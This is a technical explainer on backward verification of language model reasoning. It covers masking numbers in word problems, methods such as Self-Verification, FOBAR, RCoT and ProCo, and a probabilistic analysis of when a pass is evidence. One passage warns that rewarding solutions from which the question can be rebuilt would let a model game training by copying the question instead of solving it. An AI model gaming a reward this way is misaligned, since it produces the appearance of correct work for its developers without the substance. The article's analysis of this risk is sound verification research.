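# Backward verification of language model reasoning by reconstructing the question

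## What does it mean to check an answer backward?

Backward verification is a way to check answers from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It assumes an answer is correct and works backward from it to something already known, usually a number or a statement in the question. If the result doesn't match what is known, the answer is probably wrong. Researchers have used this method mostly on mathematics problems and logic puzzles, because these state their facts explicitly, so there is something definite to compare the result with.

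Suppose a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and then buys 6 more. It now has 23 − 20 + 6 = 9 apples. A pupil could check the 9 by doing the sum again, or could check it backward by covering the 23 and working it out from the answer. If the cafeteria ended with 9 apples after using 20 and buying 6, it started with 9 − 6 + 20 = 23, which matches the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a language model answered 27 when it had to reply without any working. The same check on 27 gives 27 − 6 + 20 = 41 apples instead of 23, so 27 is wrong.

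The numbers 9 and 27 are candidate answers, meaning answers not yet checked. Each fact in the question (the 23, the 20, the 6) is a condition, and the one covered by the thumb is a masked condition.

Masking differs slightly from the substitution that most people learn in algebra. In substitution, the checker puts the answer into the equation and sees whether the two sides agree, with every number in view. In masking, the checker has to produce the missing number without seeing it. This difference hardly matters for a pupil, but it may matter more for a language model, because models that judge solutions are easily misled by wrong ones that look plausible. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this weakness partly to the models' training on mostly correct solutions.

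### Forward checks

A language model writes its reply piece by piece, computing a probability for each possible next piece. The software can pick the most likely piece every time, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. Drawing at random is called sampling, and it can produce a different solution to the same question on each run.

Models do much better on multi-step problems if they write the steps down. Wei and colleagues prompted them to do this by putting a few worked examples before the question, eight in most of the arithmetic tests. They called the written steps a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, the model in the cafeteria example reached 9.

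The steps can still go wrong. When Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA, a Google model of the time, they judged 46% of them almost right apart from a calculation error or a missing step. The rest contained a major misunderstanding or were incoherent. They also read 50 solutions with correct answers and found that two had reached the answer by coincidence, so a correct final number is good evidence of sound reasoning but not proof.

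One popular remedy is to ask the model the same question many times and keep the most common final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) did this with 40 sampled solutions per question. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method, called self-consistency, assumes that correct solutions are more likely than incorrect ones to agree on an answer. It doesn't rely on the model's own confidence, which would have been a poor guide because PaLM assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect solutions.

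Majority voting fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the model must find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. Out of 40 sampled solutions, 16 gave the correct answer, 21, and 24 gave 23, so the vote went to 23. (The middle number is 23, which you get by dividing 69 by 3 and stopping one step early.) Jiang and colleagues then masked the 69 and had the model work out the total from each candidate ten times. It got 69 every time from 21 and 75 every time from 23. The example shows how checking backward could recover a correct answer that the vote rejected, but it is a single case chosen by the people who proposed the method, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

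Another way to check an answer is to use a trained verifier, a model that has learned to score new solutions from examples marked right or wrong. The system then keeps the solution with the best score. People have to mark many solutions to train the verifier, and its scores come without reasons, as Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) objected in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*. A verdict check takes less work. It consists of showing a model the question and an answer and asking whether the answer is right. Solving again, voting, scoring and judging are all forward checks because they start from the question and either work toward an answer or assess an existing one.

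### What a backward check recovers

A backward check starts from the answer and tries to reconstruct the question, and methods differ mainly in how much of it they try to recover.

The smallest part of a question to reconstruct is a single masked condition. Weng and colleagues mask each number in the question in turn and prefer the candidate answer that lets the model recover the most numbers. Jiang and colleagues do much the same and combine the result with the vote among candidate answers. In both methods, the model receives the masked question and a candidate answer and predicts the missing number, which a program can compare with the original without any judgment. The check doesn't use the reasoning that produced the candidate, so it can't identify the faulty step.

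A more ambitious check reconstructs the whole question. The answer alone isn't enough for this, because countless questions have the answer 9, so *RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the full written solution. The model reads the solution and writes down the question it seems to answer. The system then splits the reconstructed and original questions into separate conditions and compares the lists to find conditions that the solution left out or added. It also compares what the two questions ask for, in case the solution answered a different question.

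In one of their examples, a truck carrying boxes has to cross a bridge with a 5,000-pound limit. The driver and empty truck together weigh 3,755 pounds and each box weighs 15, so the truck can carry at most 83 boxes. ChatGPT treated the 15 pounds as the weight of the contents alone, added a pound for the box itself, and got 77. Every later step follows from the 16-pound total, but a question reconstructed from this solution would have 16-pound boxes instead of the original 15-pound ones.

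This approach is appealing because a mismatch comes with an explanation, which Xue and colleagues give back to the model as a correction. They fault Weng's method for yielding only a right or wrong verdict. The drawback of reconstructing the question is that, in practice, the model itself has to judge whether two pieces of prose mean the same thing. Jiang and colleagues object that such a complicated comparison may go wrong, whereas matching two numbers would not.

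In a logic puzzle, checking an answer backward means recovering the premises that a conclusion needs. The model gets a list of facts and rules in ordinary sentences, together with a statement to prove or disprove. Suppose one rule is that all rough, cold people are blue, and the statement is that Eric is blue. The statement holds if Eric is rough and cold, so the model looks for those two premises among the facts. If one is missing, it looks for another rule that would establish it. This is called backward chaining, and *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduces a system in which a language model carries out each of the small steps. The check compares what the conclusion requires with what the text supplies, and the result can be "proved", "disproved" or "unknown". "Unknown" is useful because a conclusion can be unsupported without being false.

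Backward chaining is verification in a somewhat loose sense, because the facts remain visible throughout and LAMBADA searches for its own proof instead of checking one written by another model. A more recent method, *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025), is closer to an ordinary check. It starts by asserting that the conclusion is true, then reasons back toward the premises and tests each step.

### One name, several procedures

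The vocabulary in this field is a mess, and it causes real confusion about which results bear on what.

In 2022, Weng and colleagues used the term "backward verification" for two different checks in their Self-Verification method. For arithmetic, they mask a number and have the model predict it, which is a backward check. For questions without convenient numbers, they show the model all the conditions along with the candidate's conclusion and have it reply true or false. This second version is very nearly a verdict check, because the model doesn't recover anything.

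Later papers use the term "backward verification" more broadly. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) use it for having a model read a problem and a candidate answer and then output PASS or FAIL. They train a model to do this well, but their results concern these verdicts and are not evidence for or against reconstructing the question.

Some recent systems fall in between. Zhang and colleagues pair a forward agent, which follows a solution from the first line to the last, with a backward agent, which works back from the final answer to the problem statement to check whether the solution meets every requirement. The backward agent can see the question throughout, and the output is again true or false. In *BiVerify*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a model substitute the candidate answer into the problem's equations and test it against the stated limits, using algebra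 software for the exact calculations. This check has a firmer basis than a model's opinion because anyone can confirm that an equation is violated, but the model can still see the question.

A practical way to tell the procedures apart is to look at what each one produces before the pass or fail. If it produces a number, a question or a set of premises that one can compare with the original, it is a backward check in the sense used here. A procedure that produces only a judgment is a verdict check, whatever the paper calls it.

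### Where the idea came from

Checking an answer by putting it back into its problem is about as old as written mathematics. The Rhind papyrus, which an Egyptian scribe copied around 1650 BC from a text some two centuries older, has a series of problems that end with this kind of check. In one of them, as translated in *The Rhind Mathematical Papyrus* (Chace, Manning and Archibald, 1927), a quantity plus its half plus its quarter makes 10. The scribe finds the quantity, which we would write as 5 5/7, then adds its half and its quarter to it. The whole numbers and simpler fractions come to 9 5/8, and he shows that the remaining fractions make up the missing 3/8. He knew the total was supposed to be 10 and used it during the check, so this is substitution and not masking.

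In *How to Solve It*, his 1945 handbook for mathematics students, George Polya separates checking the result of a finished solution from checking its argument. This distinction also applies well to backward verification. Recovering a masked number tests the result, while chaining back to the premises tests the argument. Rebuilding the question from a written solution partly tests both.

Backward chaining comes from classical artificial intelligence, where programs reasoned with explicit rules. A program that starts from the goal avoids deriving everything its facts imply, most of which is irrelevant. The programming language Prolog, which dates from 1972, works this way. Jiang and colleagues treat "backward reasoning" and "backward chaining" as the same thing, though a Prolog program looking for a proof is doing a rather different job from a model working out a hidden 69.

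Backward checking also has roots in translation. People have long checked a translation by having someone else translate it back into the original language and comparing the two texts. In machine translation, "back-translation" came to mean running text through a translator in the reverse direction to create extra training examples. Dual learning, introduced in 2016, restored the comparison. It trains two translation models together, say English to French and French to English, by translating a sentence into the other language and back and rewarding the models partly for how well they recover the original.

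Language model versions of backward checking followed soon after chain-of-thought prompting, which had models write out reasoning worth checking. Self-Verification and LAMBADA appeared in 2022, and Xue's and Jiang's methods came a year later.

### Two things to find out

Backward checking needs to catch errors that forward checks miss to justify the extra computation. Jiang and colleagues make eight attempts for every masked number and every candidate answer, so the cafeteria problem, with three numbers and two candidates, would need 48 extra runs of the model. Those runs could have gone into a bigger vote. But Jiang and colleagues found that larger votes soon stop helping. They also found that in about 60% of the questions where the vote failed, at least one of the sampled solutions had the correct answer, so a better check could have picked it out.

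The same model works in both directions, so it may repeat its mistake. For example, it might leave out the 6 apples bought after lunch and answer 3. If the 23 is then masked and the model leaves out the purchase again, it computes 3 + 20 and gets 23. This matches the original number, so the wrong answer gets a false pass. Masking the 6 would probably have exposed the error, since the missing number would come out as zero. The opposite failure, rejecting a right answer, is a false alarm.

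A wrong solution might pass the check if it repeats the question. Suppose a solution to the cafeteria problem restates all the facts in its first two lines, subtracts correctly, and then ends with 3 + 6 = 10. The question can be rebuilt word for word from those two lines. Xue and colleagues assume that a solution is correct when the comparison finds no discrepancy, so this one might well pass. In a single check, that is only an occasional miss. It becomes more serious if a developer trains a model by rewarding solutions from which the question can be rebuilt, because copying the question is much easier than solving it.

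## When does recovering the question show that the answer is right?

A word problem with a numerical answer can be treated as a function f that maps the numbers in the question, x₁ to xₙ, to the correct answer y = f(x₁, ..., xₙ). In the cafeteria problem, f(23, 20, 6) = 23 − 20 + 6 = 9. A backward check hides one number, say x₁, solves for it with the candidate answer in place of y, and passes the candidate if the result matches the hidden number.

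If the checker solves the equation correctly, a pass proves that the candidate is right. The checker has found a value of x₁ for which f gives the candidate, and a pass means that this value is the hidden number, so the candidate is the answer to the original question. A failure proves that the candidate is wrong only if f is one-to-one, or invertible, meaning that it gives a different answer for every value of x₁. Otherwise, another value of x₁ might lead to the same answer, and the checker might have found that one instead.

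So passing the check and being right are equivalent only if f is one-to-one in the hidden number and the checker uses the true f. In the cafeteria problem, f is one-to-one, since starting with one more apple always leaves one more at the end. But the checker may not use the true f, because it gets the question in words, as the solver did, and has to work out the calculation from them.

### Several questions with the same answer

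If 100 people travel in buses with 12 seats each, they need 9 buses, because 8 would hold only 96. If the check hides the 100 and tries to recover it from the answer, all twelve numbers from 97 to 108 fit, but only 100 counts as a match. A model would probably multiply 9 by 12, get 108 and wrongly reject the correct answer.

A wrong answer can also pass the multiplication check. A solver that divides 100 by 12 without rounding up gets 8⅓ buses, and 8⅓ × 12 = 100. The check misses the error because multiplying by 12 reverses only the division, while the true f also rounds up.

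Hiding the 12 works better. With 100 people and 9 buses, 12 is the only whole number of seats per bus that fits, since 11 seats would mean 10 buses and 13 would mean 8. So whether a question is safe to check can depend on which number the checker hides.

Any calculation that throws information away can cause this problem. *A2RBench* (2026), a paper on generating reasoning puzzles automatically, gives the example of taking a number's last digit. The numbers 15, 25 and 35 all give 5, so nobody can tell from the 5 which number it came from.

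Still, most mathematics problems seem to contain at least one number that a checker could recover. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made new test problems from old ones by hiding a number, supplying the correct answer and having a language model rewrite the result as a natural question. Rewritten questions were thrown out if a model found more than one answer or could read the hidden number directly from the text. This left usable versions of 96 out of 100 GSM8K problems and 56 out of 60 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. But the program could try another number when one failed, so these figures don't show what share of the numbers in a typical question would work.

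Some numbers in a question do not affect the answer. Weng and colleagues give the example of Dana, who works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday at $13 an hour. The question is how much she earns at the weekend, and the answer is $169 however long she works on Friday. If the checker hides the 9, it cannot work that number out from the answer.

This is why Weng's method hides every number in turn instead of picking one at random. Jiang and colleagues add that an irrelevant number probably can't be predicted from any candidate answer, so it shouldn't change which candidate wins. That is reasonable for ranking candidates, but if a single answer has to recover every number, the correct $169 would still fail on the 9.

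Even the ranking can be wrong. Suppose another candidate answer is $286, from a solver that counted Friday as part of the weekend. Asking the checker for the Friday hours suggests that they matter, so it might count them too. It would then recover 9 hours from $286 and 0 hours from $169, which would favor the wrong answer.

A verifier can avoid these false alarms by leaving every number in view and checking only whether the candidate answer satisfies the conditions. Nine buses hold 100 people and pass this test, but so would ten. In the bridge problem, ChatGPT's wrong answer of 77 boxes brings the truck to 4,910 pounds, which is under the 5,000-pound limit, although the truck could carry 83 boxes. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can meet the conditions they check without fully answering the question, and they use a forward check to cover this. Hiding the 5,000 would have exposed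 the error, because working back from 77 boxes of 15 pounds gives 4,910 instead. This stricter test catches more wrong answers but also rejects more right ones.

### A mistake that survives the round trip

Xue and colleagues describe a question in which someone has moved a meeting to "tomorrow, 10/16/1924" and the model has to give the date one year before today. Today is therefore October 15, 1924, and the answer is October 15, 1923. ChatGPT took October 16 as today's date and answered October 16, 1923.

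Suppose a checker hides the date in the question and misreads "tomorrow" in the same way. It adds a year to the wrong answer, October 16, 1923, gets October 16, 1924, and accepts the answer because this matches the hidden date. Given the correct answer, it would get October 15, 1924, and reject the answer, even though its arithmetic is right in both cases.

The same thing happens with any one-to-one misreading. If the solver and the checker both use some wrong function g instead of f, the candidate is g(x₁), and undoing g gives x₁ again, however badly g misrepresents the question. To catch the error, the checker has to read the question better than the solver did. In this example, it would work out that today is October 16, 1924, conclude that tomorrow is October 17, and find a mismatch.

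Rebuilding the whole question might work better in this case. ChatGPT's solution begins by stating that the current date is 10/16/1924, so a question written from that solution would probably give October 16 as today's date. Comparing it with the original could reveal that "tomorrow" was missing.

Other consistency checks also miss wrong answers that are consistent with each other. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested language models on pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If a model accepts both, it must be wrong about one, and a program can detect this without doing any arithmetic. But the program can't detect the error if the model accepts only the false claim, because its answers are consistent. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions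 exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, while the rest produced no contradiction.

A checker that reads the question correctly can still make an arithmetic mistake in the reversed calculation. Such mistakes mostly lead it to reject right answers. If it works out 9 − 6 + 20 as 22 instead of 23, it rejects the correct answer of 9 apples. To accept the wrong answer of 27, it would have to work out 27 − 6 + 20 as exactly 23 instead of 41. Repeating the check helps with random mistakes like these, and both Weng's and Jiang's methods repeat it. Weng and colleagues also found that a single check too often left candidate answers tied.

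Zhao and colleagues found a less random kind of error, in which a model answers the reversed question with the answer to the original one. In one example, the model correctly calculated −1, rejected it because a number of feet can't be negative, and settled on 20, the original answer. They suspect that models have memorized some of the answers, but the reversed question also contains the original answer, so copying could explain part of the effect. The error was uncommon, occurring in 1.4% of replies to reversed GSM8K problems and 2.9% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

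### How much a pass is worth

Since a language model can misread or miscalculate, a pass is evidence and not proof. Bayes' rule gives its strength. Take the odds that the answer is right before the check, and multiply them by the pass rate of right answers divided by the pass rate of wrong ones:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right, which is odds of 4 to 1, and right answers pass the backward check twice as often as wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues measured roughly that ratio for recovering hidden numbers. Passing the check once raises the odds to 8 to 1, or about an 89% chance that the answer is right.

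The ratio of the pass rates for right and wrong answers determines how strongly a pass supports an answer, but the effect of a failure depends on the rates themselves. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones pass, then 640 right answers and 80 wrong ones pass, so 89% of the passing answers are right. The other 160 right answers and 120 wrong ones fail, so a developer who discarded every failure would lose more right answers than wrong ones. If the pass rates were 40% and 20%, 89% of the passing answers would still be right, but so would 75% of the failing ones. With a check this weak, it makes more sense to try the question again after a failure than to reject the answer.

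A pass is no evidence that the candidate answer is right if the model can find the hidden number without using the candidate. One of the problems that Zhao and colleagues had trouble reversing is to count the ways 7 people can sit around a table if no two of "the 3 people Pierre, Rosa, and Thomas" sit together. If the 3 is hidden, the model can recover it by counting the names. Right and wrong candidates would then pass equally often, so the ratio would be one and a pass wouldn't change the odds that the candidate is right.

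The twofold ratio is also an average over many questions, and can be very different for a particular one. On the date question, a checker that misreads "tomorrow" passes the wrong answer and fails the right one, so a pass should make us less confident in the answer.

### Why repeated passes add less than they seem to

Passing three independent checks would double the odds three times, from 4:1 to 32:1, a probability of about 97%. Checks are independent if, once we know whether the answer is right, the result of one doesn't help us predict the result of the next. This is rarely true when the same model reads the same words each time.

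If right answers among the 1,000 fail only through random slips, and the wrong answers that pass are all misreadings that the checker shares, then all 80 misreadings pass every check. Only about 410 of the 800 right answers pass three checks. An answer with three passes therefore has about an 84% chance of being right, down from 89% after one pass, because the extra checks remove right answers and leave all the misreadings in place.

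This is an extreme case, but plenty of evidence shows that models repeat their mistakes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed runs by 53 people in a graduate computer science course who put the same questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on most questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The participants wrote their own prompts, so rewording the question didn't reliably help. For 28% of the questions, everyone who ran them on GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer that the model repeated confidently. These results come from a model that is now old and was solving the questions forward, and a backward question at least changes the task, but they show that repetition alone is weak evidence that an answer is right.

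There is a formula for discounting repeated evidence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses it to work out how many independent votes a panel of k judges is really worth when their errors have an average correlation of φ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli had nine language models from seven families judge whether one statement follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for equally accurate independent judges.

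With the same correlation, three backward passes would count as about 1.7 independent ones, and the 97% would shrink to roughly 93%. This estimate is rough because the formula reduces the dependence to one average and can't represent a misreading that passes every time. The correlation also comes from different models doing a different task, and repeated checks by one model are probably more correlated.

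Hiding a different number each time should help more than hiding the same one again. In the cafeteria problem, the wrong answer of 3 can pass the check when the 23 or the 20 is hidden, but probably not when the 6 is hidden.

Another option is to have a different model do the checking. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models will make the same mistake. If they wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

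p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims will be accepted by both. If the second model accepts only false claims that the first also accepts, the figure is 5%. So we can't tell from their accuracy alone how well one model can check the other.

Switching to another developer's model may help little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. Under the formula, the share depends on the models' own error rates as well as the correlation, and a more different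 checker may also be less accurate. There is little reason to expect better models alone to solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more correlated errors.

Models from the same family also share more of their failures on reversed problems than models from different families do. For each model, Zhao and colleagues listed the problems it could solve in the original form but not in reverse. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the average overlap was 0.28 for two models from the same family and 0.16 for two from different families. So a checker from another family would at least fail on a somewhat different set of problems.

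### What a backward probability can add

Some methods don't look for an exact match. They ask how probable the question is given the answer, and prefer the candidate that makes it most probable. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, did this with a model that reads text from right to left. Bayes' rule relates this backward probability to the ordinary forward one:

P(question | answer) = P(answer | question) × P(question) / P(answer)

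All the candidates answer the same question, so P(question) is the same for each and doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking therefore depends only on the forward probability divided by P(answer), which is how often that answer would come up across all questions.

Suppose a model gives the answer 10 a probability of 30% and the answer 83 a probability of 25%, so forward scoring slightly favors 10. Across all questions, the model's answer is 10 in 3% of cases and 83 in only 0.1%. Backward scoring divides each probability by the answer's overall frequency, which gives 0.30/0.03 = 10 for 10 and 0.25/0.001 = 250 for 83. It therefore favors 83 by 25 to 1, even though the model hasn't rechecked the problem. This reversal helps if the model favored 10 only because it is a common answer, and hurts if 10 is correct.

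Yin and colleagues combine the two directions, with a weight λ between 0 and 1 for the backward one. If the backward model is a perfect inverse of the forward model, taking logarithms gives

log score = log P(answer | question) − λ log P(answer) + constant

The middle term penalizes generic answers, and a perfect inverse adds nothing else. Any further information must come from the forward and backward directions making different errors.

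Real models do differ in this way. *Dual Supervised Learning* (2017) points out that perfect forward and backward models would together satisfy Bayes' rule, but separately trained models may not. Its method trains the two models to be more consistent with each other. This may well improve both, but it could make verification less effective, since comparing two models that always agree can't reveal their mistakes.

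Suppose the backward model's estimate is the perfect inverse multiplied by some factor r, which varies from answer to answer. This disagreement with the perfect inverse improves the ranking only if r is larger, on the whole, for right answers than for wrong ones. If r varies at random, the disagreement only adds noise.

Yin and colleagues make nearly the same assumption. They hypothesize that a solution with invented or missing steps makes the original question harder to recover. They prove that if a right and a wrong solution have about the same forward probability, and the question is more probable given the right one, then the right one gets the better combined score. The proof is sound, but the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption, so experiments have to show how often the assumption holds.

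They also argue that the backward direction should give a clearer signal, because a long solution leaves less uncertainty about a short question than the question leaves about the solution. But a wrong solution that copies out the question also leaves very little uncertainty about it, so low uncertainty alone doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Machine translation researchers had relied on the round trip for several years when Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Dual Learning* that it clearly worked in practice but that the theoretical understanding of it was "still very limited".

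For mathematics problems, there is a plausible reason to expect different errors in the two directions. In the problem of the three odd numbers, a model has to divide 69 by 3 and subtract 2. To recover the 69 from the answer, it adds 21, 23 and 25, which gives it no opportunity to repeat a mistake in the division. But both calculations depend on the same reading of the problem, so backward checks should be better at catching errors of calculation than errors of comprehension.

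## How is a hidden condition recovered from a candidate answer?

A simple program can hide a number by replacing its digits in the question with an X. Methods differ in how they tell the model about the candidate answer, which numbers they hide and what they do after a mismatch.

### Self-Verification: counting the matches

Weng and colleagues begin by sampling five solutions and collecting the different answers. For each answer, the model rewrites the question as a statement. In the cafeteria problem, the answer 9 would give "The cafeteria has 9 apples." The program then hides one of the original numbers, adds the statement and asks for X:

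*The cafeteria had X apples. It used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The cafeteria has 9 apples. What is the answer of X?*

A few worked examples before this question show the model how to write an equation and solve it for X. The program takes the first number after the words "The answer is" and compares it with the hidden one. It repeats this ten times for each hidden number and each candidate answer, then selects the candidate with the most matches.

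Only the ranking of the candidate answers matters, because even a correct answer can score low. In the example of Dana's wages, when given the correct answer of $169, the model recovered her Saturday hours in 8 of 10 attempts but never recovered the irrelevant Friday hours. Across all four numbers, the model made 19 matches out of a possible 40.

For a question with R conditions and P attempts at each, the score of a candidate answer y is

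score(y) = Σₚ Σᵣ 1[Mₚ(Q − fᵣ + f_y) = fᵣ]

Q is the set of conditions, fᵣ is the hidden condition, f_y is the statement made from the candidate answer, and Mₚ is the model's reply on attempt p. The bracket counts as 1 if the reply matches the hidden condition and 0 if it doesn't.

The true-or-false version, for questions without convenient numbers, counts how often the model replies true:

score(y) = Σₚ 1[Mₚ(Q + f_y) = true]

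The published paper swaps the labels on these two formulas. It assigns the double sum to the true-or-false version, which has no hidden conditions to add up. The accompanying text describes both versions correctly.

Weng and colleagues give an example in which the two versions give different results. Tim needs 6 lemons for each cup of juice and one cup of juice for each gallon of lemonade. He is making 4 gallons, plus an extra one that is twice as tart, so he needs 24 + 12 = 36 lemons. When the model had to say whether 36 was right, it solved the problem forward again, doubled the 24 instead of the 6, and rejected the answer. When the program hid the number of cups per gallon, the model wrote 24X + 12X = 36 and recovered the 1. Weng and colleagues suggest that having to find a specific number makes the model use the candidate answer, which it can otherwise neglect.

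### FOBAR: combining the matches with the vote

Rewriting the question as a statement gives the model another chance to make a mistake. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a class has 50 students, of whom 10 like baking, 5 like basketball, and the rest like either video games or music. Twice as many like music as basketball, and the question is how many like video games. The answer is 50 − 10 − 5 − 10 = 25. The model's rewritten version mistakenly had twice as many students liking video games as basketball, which would be 10, and then gave the number as 25 in the next sentence. It no longer included the number who like music, so the total of 50 could not be worked out.

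FOBAR (short for forward-backward reasoning) keeps the question's wording, except that x replaces the hidden condition. It then adds a fixed sentence that gives the candidate answer and asks for the value of x.

FOBAR also makes more use of the forward vote. If V(a) of the M sampled solutions give the answer a, its forward share is

P_F(a) = V(a) / M

The backward share is the candidate's portion of all the matches. If Z(a) is the number of times that the model recovers a hidden number from a, and there are k candidates, then

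P_B(a) = (Z(a) + ε) / (ΣZ + kε)

where ε is a tiny number, 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. FOBAR combines the two shares with a weight α between 0 and 1:

score(a) ∝ P_F(a)^α × P_B(a)^(1−α)

Jiang and colleagues set α to one half, which gives the geometric mean, √(P_F × P_B). In the problem of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69, the calculation goes as follows:

| | Candidate 21 | Candidate 23 |
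|---|---|---|
| Forward votes out of 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Forward share | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total recovered from the answer | 21 + 23 + 25 = 69 | 23 + 25 + 27 = 75 |
| Matches out of 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Backward share | almost 1 | 0.000000001 |
| Geometric mean | 0.63 | 0.00002 |

The vote favors 23, but the combined score overwhelmingly favors 21.

With equal weights, the winner is the candidate with the largest product of votes and matches, because the total numbers of votes and matches are the same for every candidate. Here the product is 16 × 10 = 160 for 21 and 24 × 0 = 0 for 23. For 23 to keep its lead, the model would have had to recover the 69 from it at least seven times out of ten. An appendix to the paper gives the same problem with backward shares of 0.8 and 0.2, presumably from another run, where 21 wins by only 62% to 38%.

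The vote can also keep a right answer ahead when the backward check favors a wrong one. In another of their examples, Joan finds 15 dimes in her jacket and 4 in her shorts, and the question is how much money she found. The model answered 1.9 in 70% of the forward samples and 190 in the rest. The expected answer is 1.9 dollars, but 190 is the same amount in cents, so the number of dimes can be recovered from it just as well. In the backward check, 190 got 57% of the matches, but 1.9 still has the higher combined score, 57% to 43%.

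Self-Verification would have picked 190 from the same matches. When Weng and colleagues combine it with self-consistency, they use the vote only to select the top two candidates, then use the matches to choose between them.

### ProCo: rejecting an answer and trying again

Self-Verification and FOBAR can only choose among answers that the model has already given, so they can't help if all of those are wrong. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with ProCo, a method that checks one answer at a time and prompts the model for a new one after a mismatch.

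In one of their examples, the goal is to find Jean's age. Jean is two years older than Mark. Two years ago, Mark was five years older than half Jan's age, and Jan is now 30. Jan was 28 two years ago, so Mark was 14 + 5 = 19 and Jean was 21. Jean is therefore 23 today.

The model first answered 19. ProCo then replaced the 5 in the question with X, supplied 19 as the answer and asked for X. The model calculated that X was 2, not 5, so the program rejected 19. The model's reverse calculation was also wrong, since a present age of 19 gives X = 1, but the correct result would also have led the program to reject the answer.

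The program then repeated the original question with a hint that the answer was likely not 19. This time the model answered 23. With the 5 hidden again, the model solved X + 18 = 23 and got 5, so the program accepted the answer. If 23 had failed too, the next hint would have listed both numbers.

ProCo allows up to three rounds of checking and answering again, and it can return an answer that hasn't passed the check. If a new attempt gives the same answer as the one before, ProCo accepts it even though that answer has just failed. After the third round, it accepts the latest answer without checking it. Accepting repeated answers keeps some correct answers that the check wrongly rejected, but also any wrong answer that the model keeps giving.

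A more recent system by Zou and colleagues leaves all the numbers visible. When a check fails, the system either revises the solution or keeps it and redesigns the check, since the check itself may be at fault. If it revises the solution, the checks that the earlier version passed no longer count.

### Choosing what to hide

ProCo developed from a simpler method called Progressive Rectification Prompting. In *Get an A in Math*, Wu, Jiang and Shen (2023) hid one number at random and told the model to reply "Unknown" if that number was irrelevant to the calculation. But the procedure they describe accepts a candidate only if the reply equals the hidden number, so "Unknown" would count as a mismatch and a correct answer would need another round. This may be one reason the method averaged 3.6 to 4.1 rounds on two sets of questions with irrelevant facts, and fewer than 2.5 on simpler sets without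 them.

ProCo chooses the number to hide more carefully. It uses SimCSE, a model that measures how similar sentences are in meaning, to find the sentence closest to the final question, then hides a number from that sentence, picking at random if there are several. Dana's hours for all three days are in one sentence, so if ProCo selected it, there would still be a one in three chance of hiding the irrelevant Friday hours. ProCo also hides the same number in every round, so it would probably keep rejecting $169 unless the model gave that answer twice in a row.

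Hiding every number in turn avoids having to choose one, but requiring all of them to match rejects more right answers. Wu and colleagues tested this in the 2023 paper, using only right answers to AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems. They accepted 88.2% of the answers when they hid one number, and 74.5% when the model had to recover them all. The second figure is close to what we would expect if each number failed independently, since AddSub questions contain 2.6 numbers on average and 0.882 to the power of 2.6 is 0.72. The test measures how often each rule rejects right answers, but not how many wrong answers it catches, so a program that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

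Self-Verification and FOBAR add up the matches, so a right answer can win without recovering every number.

Adding up the matches makes FOBAR sensitive to leakage. Suppose it makes eight attempts to recover the 69, and the candidates 21 and 23, with 16 and 24 forward votes, get 8 matches and 0. If the question also contained a number that the model could read off the text, each candidate would get 8 more matches. Multiplying votes by matches would then give 16 × 16 = 256 for 21 and 24 × 8 = 192 for 23, which is much closer. With two leaked numbers, both products would be 384. Each leak makes the backward shares more equal, which gives the forward vote more influence over the result.

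Leaks are easy to overlook. In one of the worked examples that Weng and colleagues wrote for date questions, the hidden number is the month in a date that Jane believes is today's, but the same sentence leaks it by saying that today is "in fact Mar 12."

### Deciding what counts as a match

FOBAR compares the recovered and hidden numbers as text. This simple method could treat 0.5 and 1/2 as different unless the program first converts them to the same form. Zhao and colleagues used Math-Verify, a program that can recognize equivalent mathematical expressions, when they generated their reversed problems.

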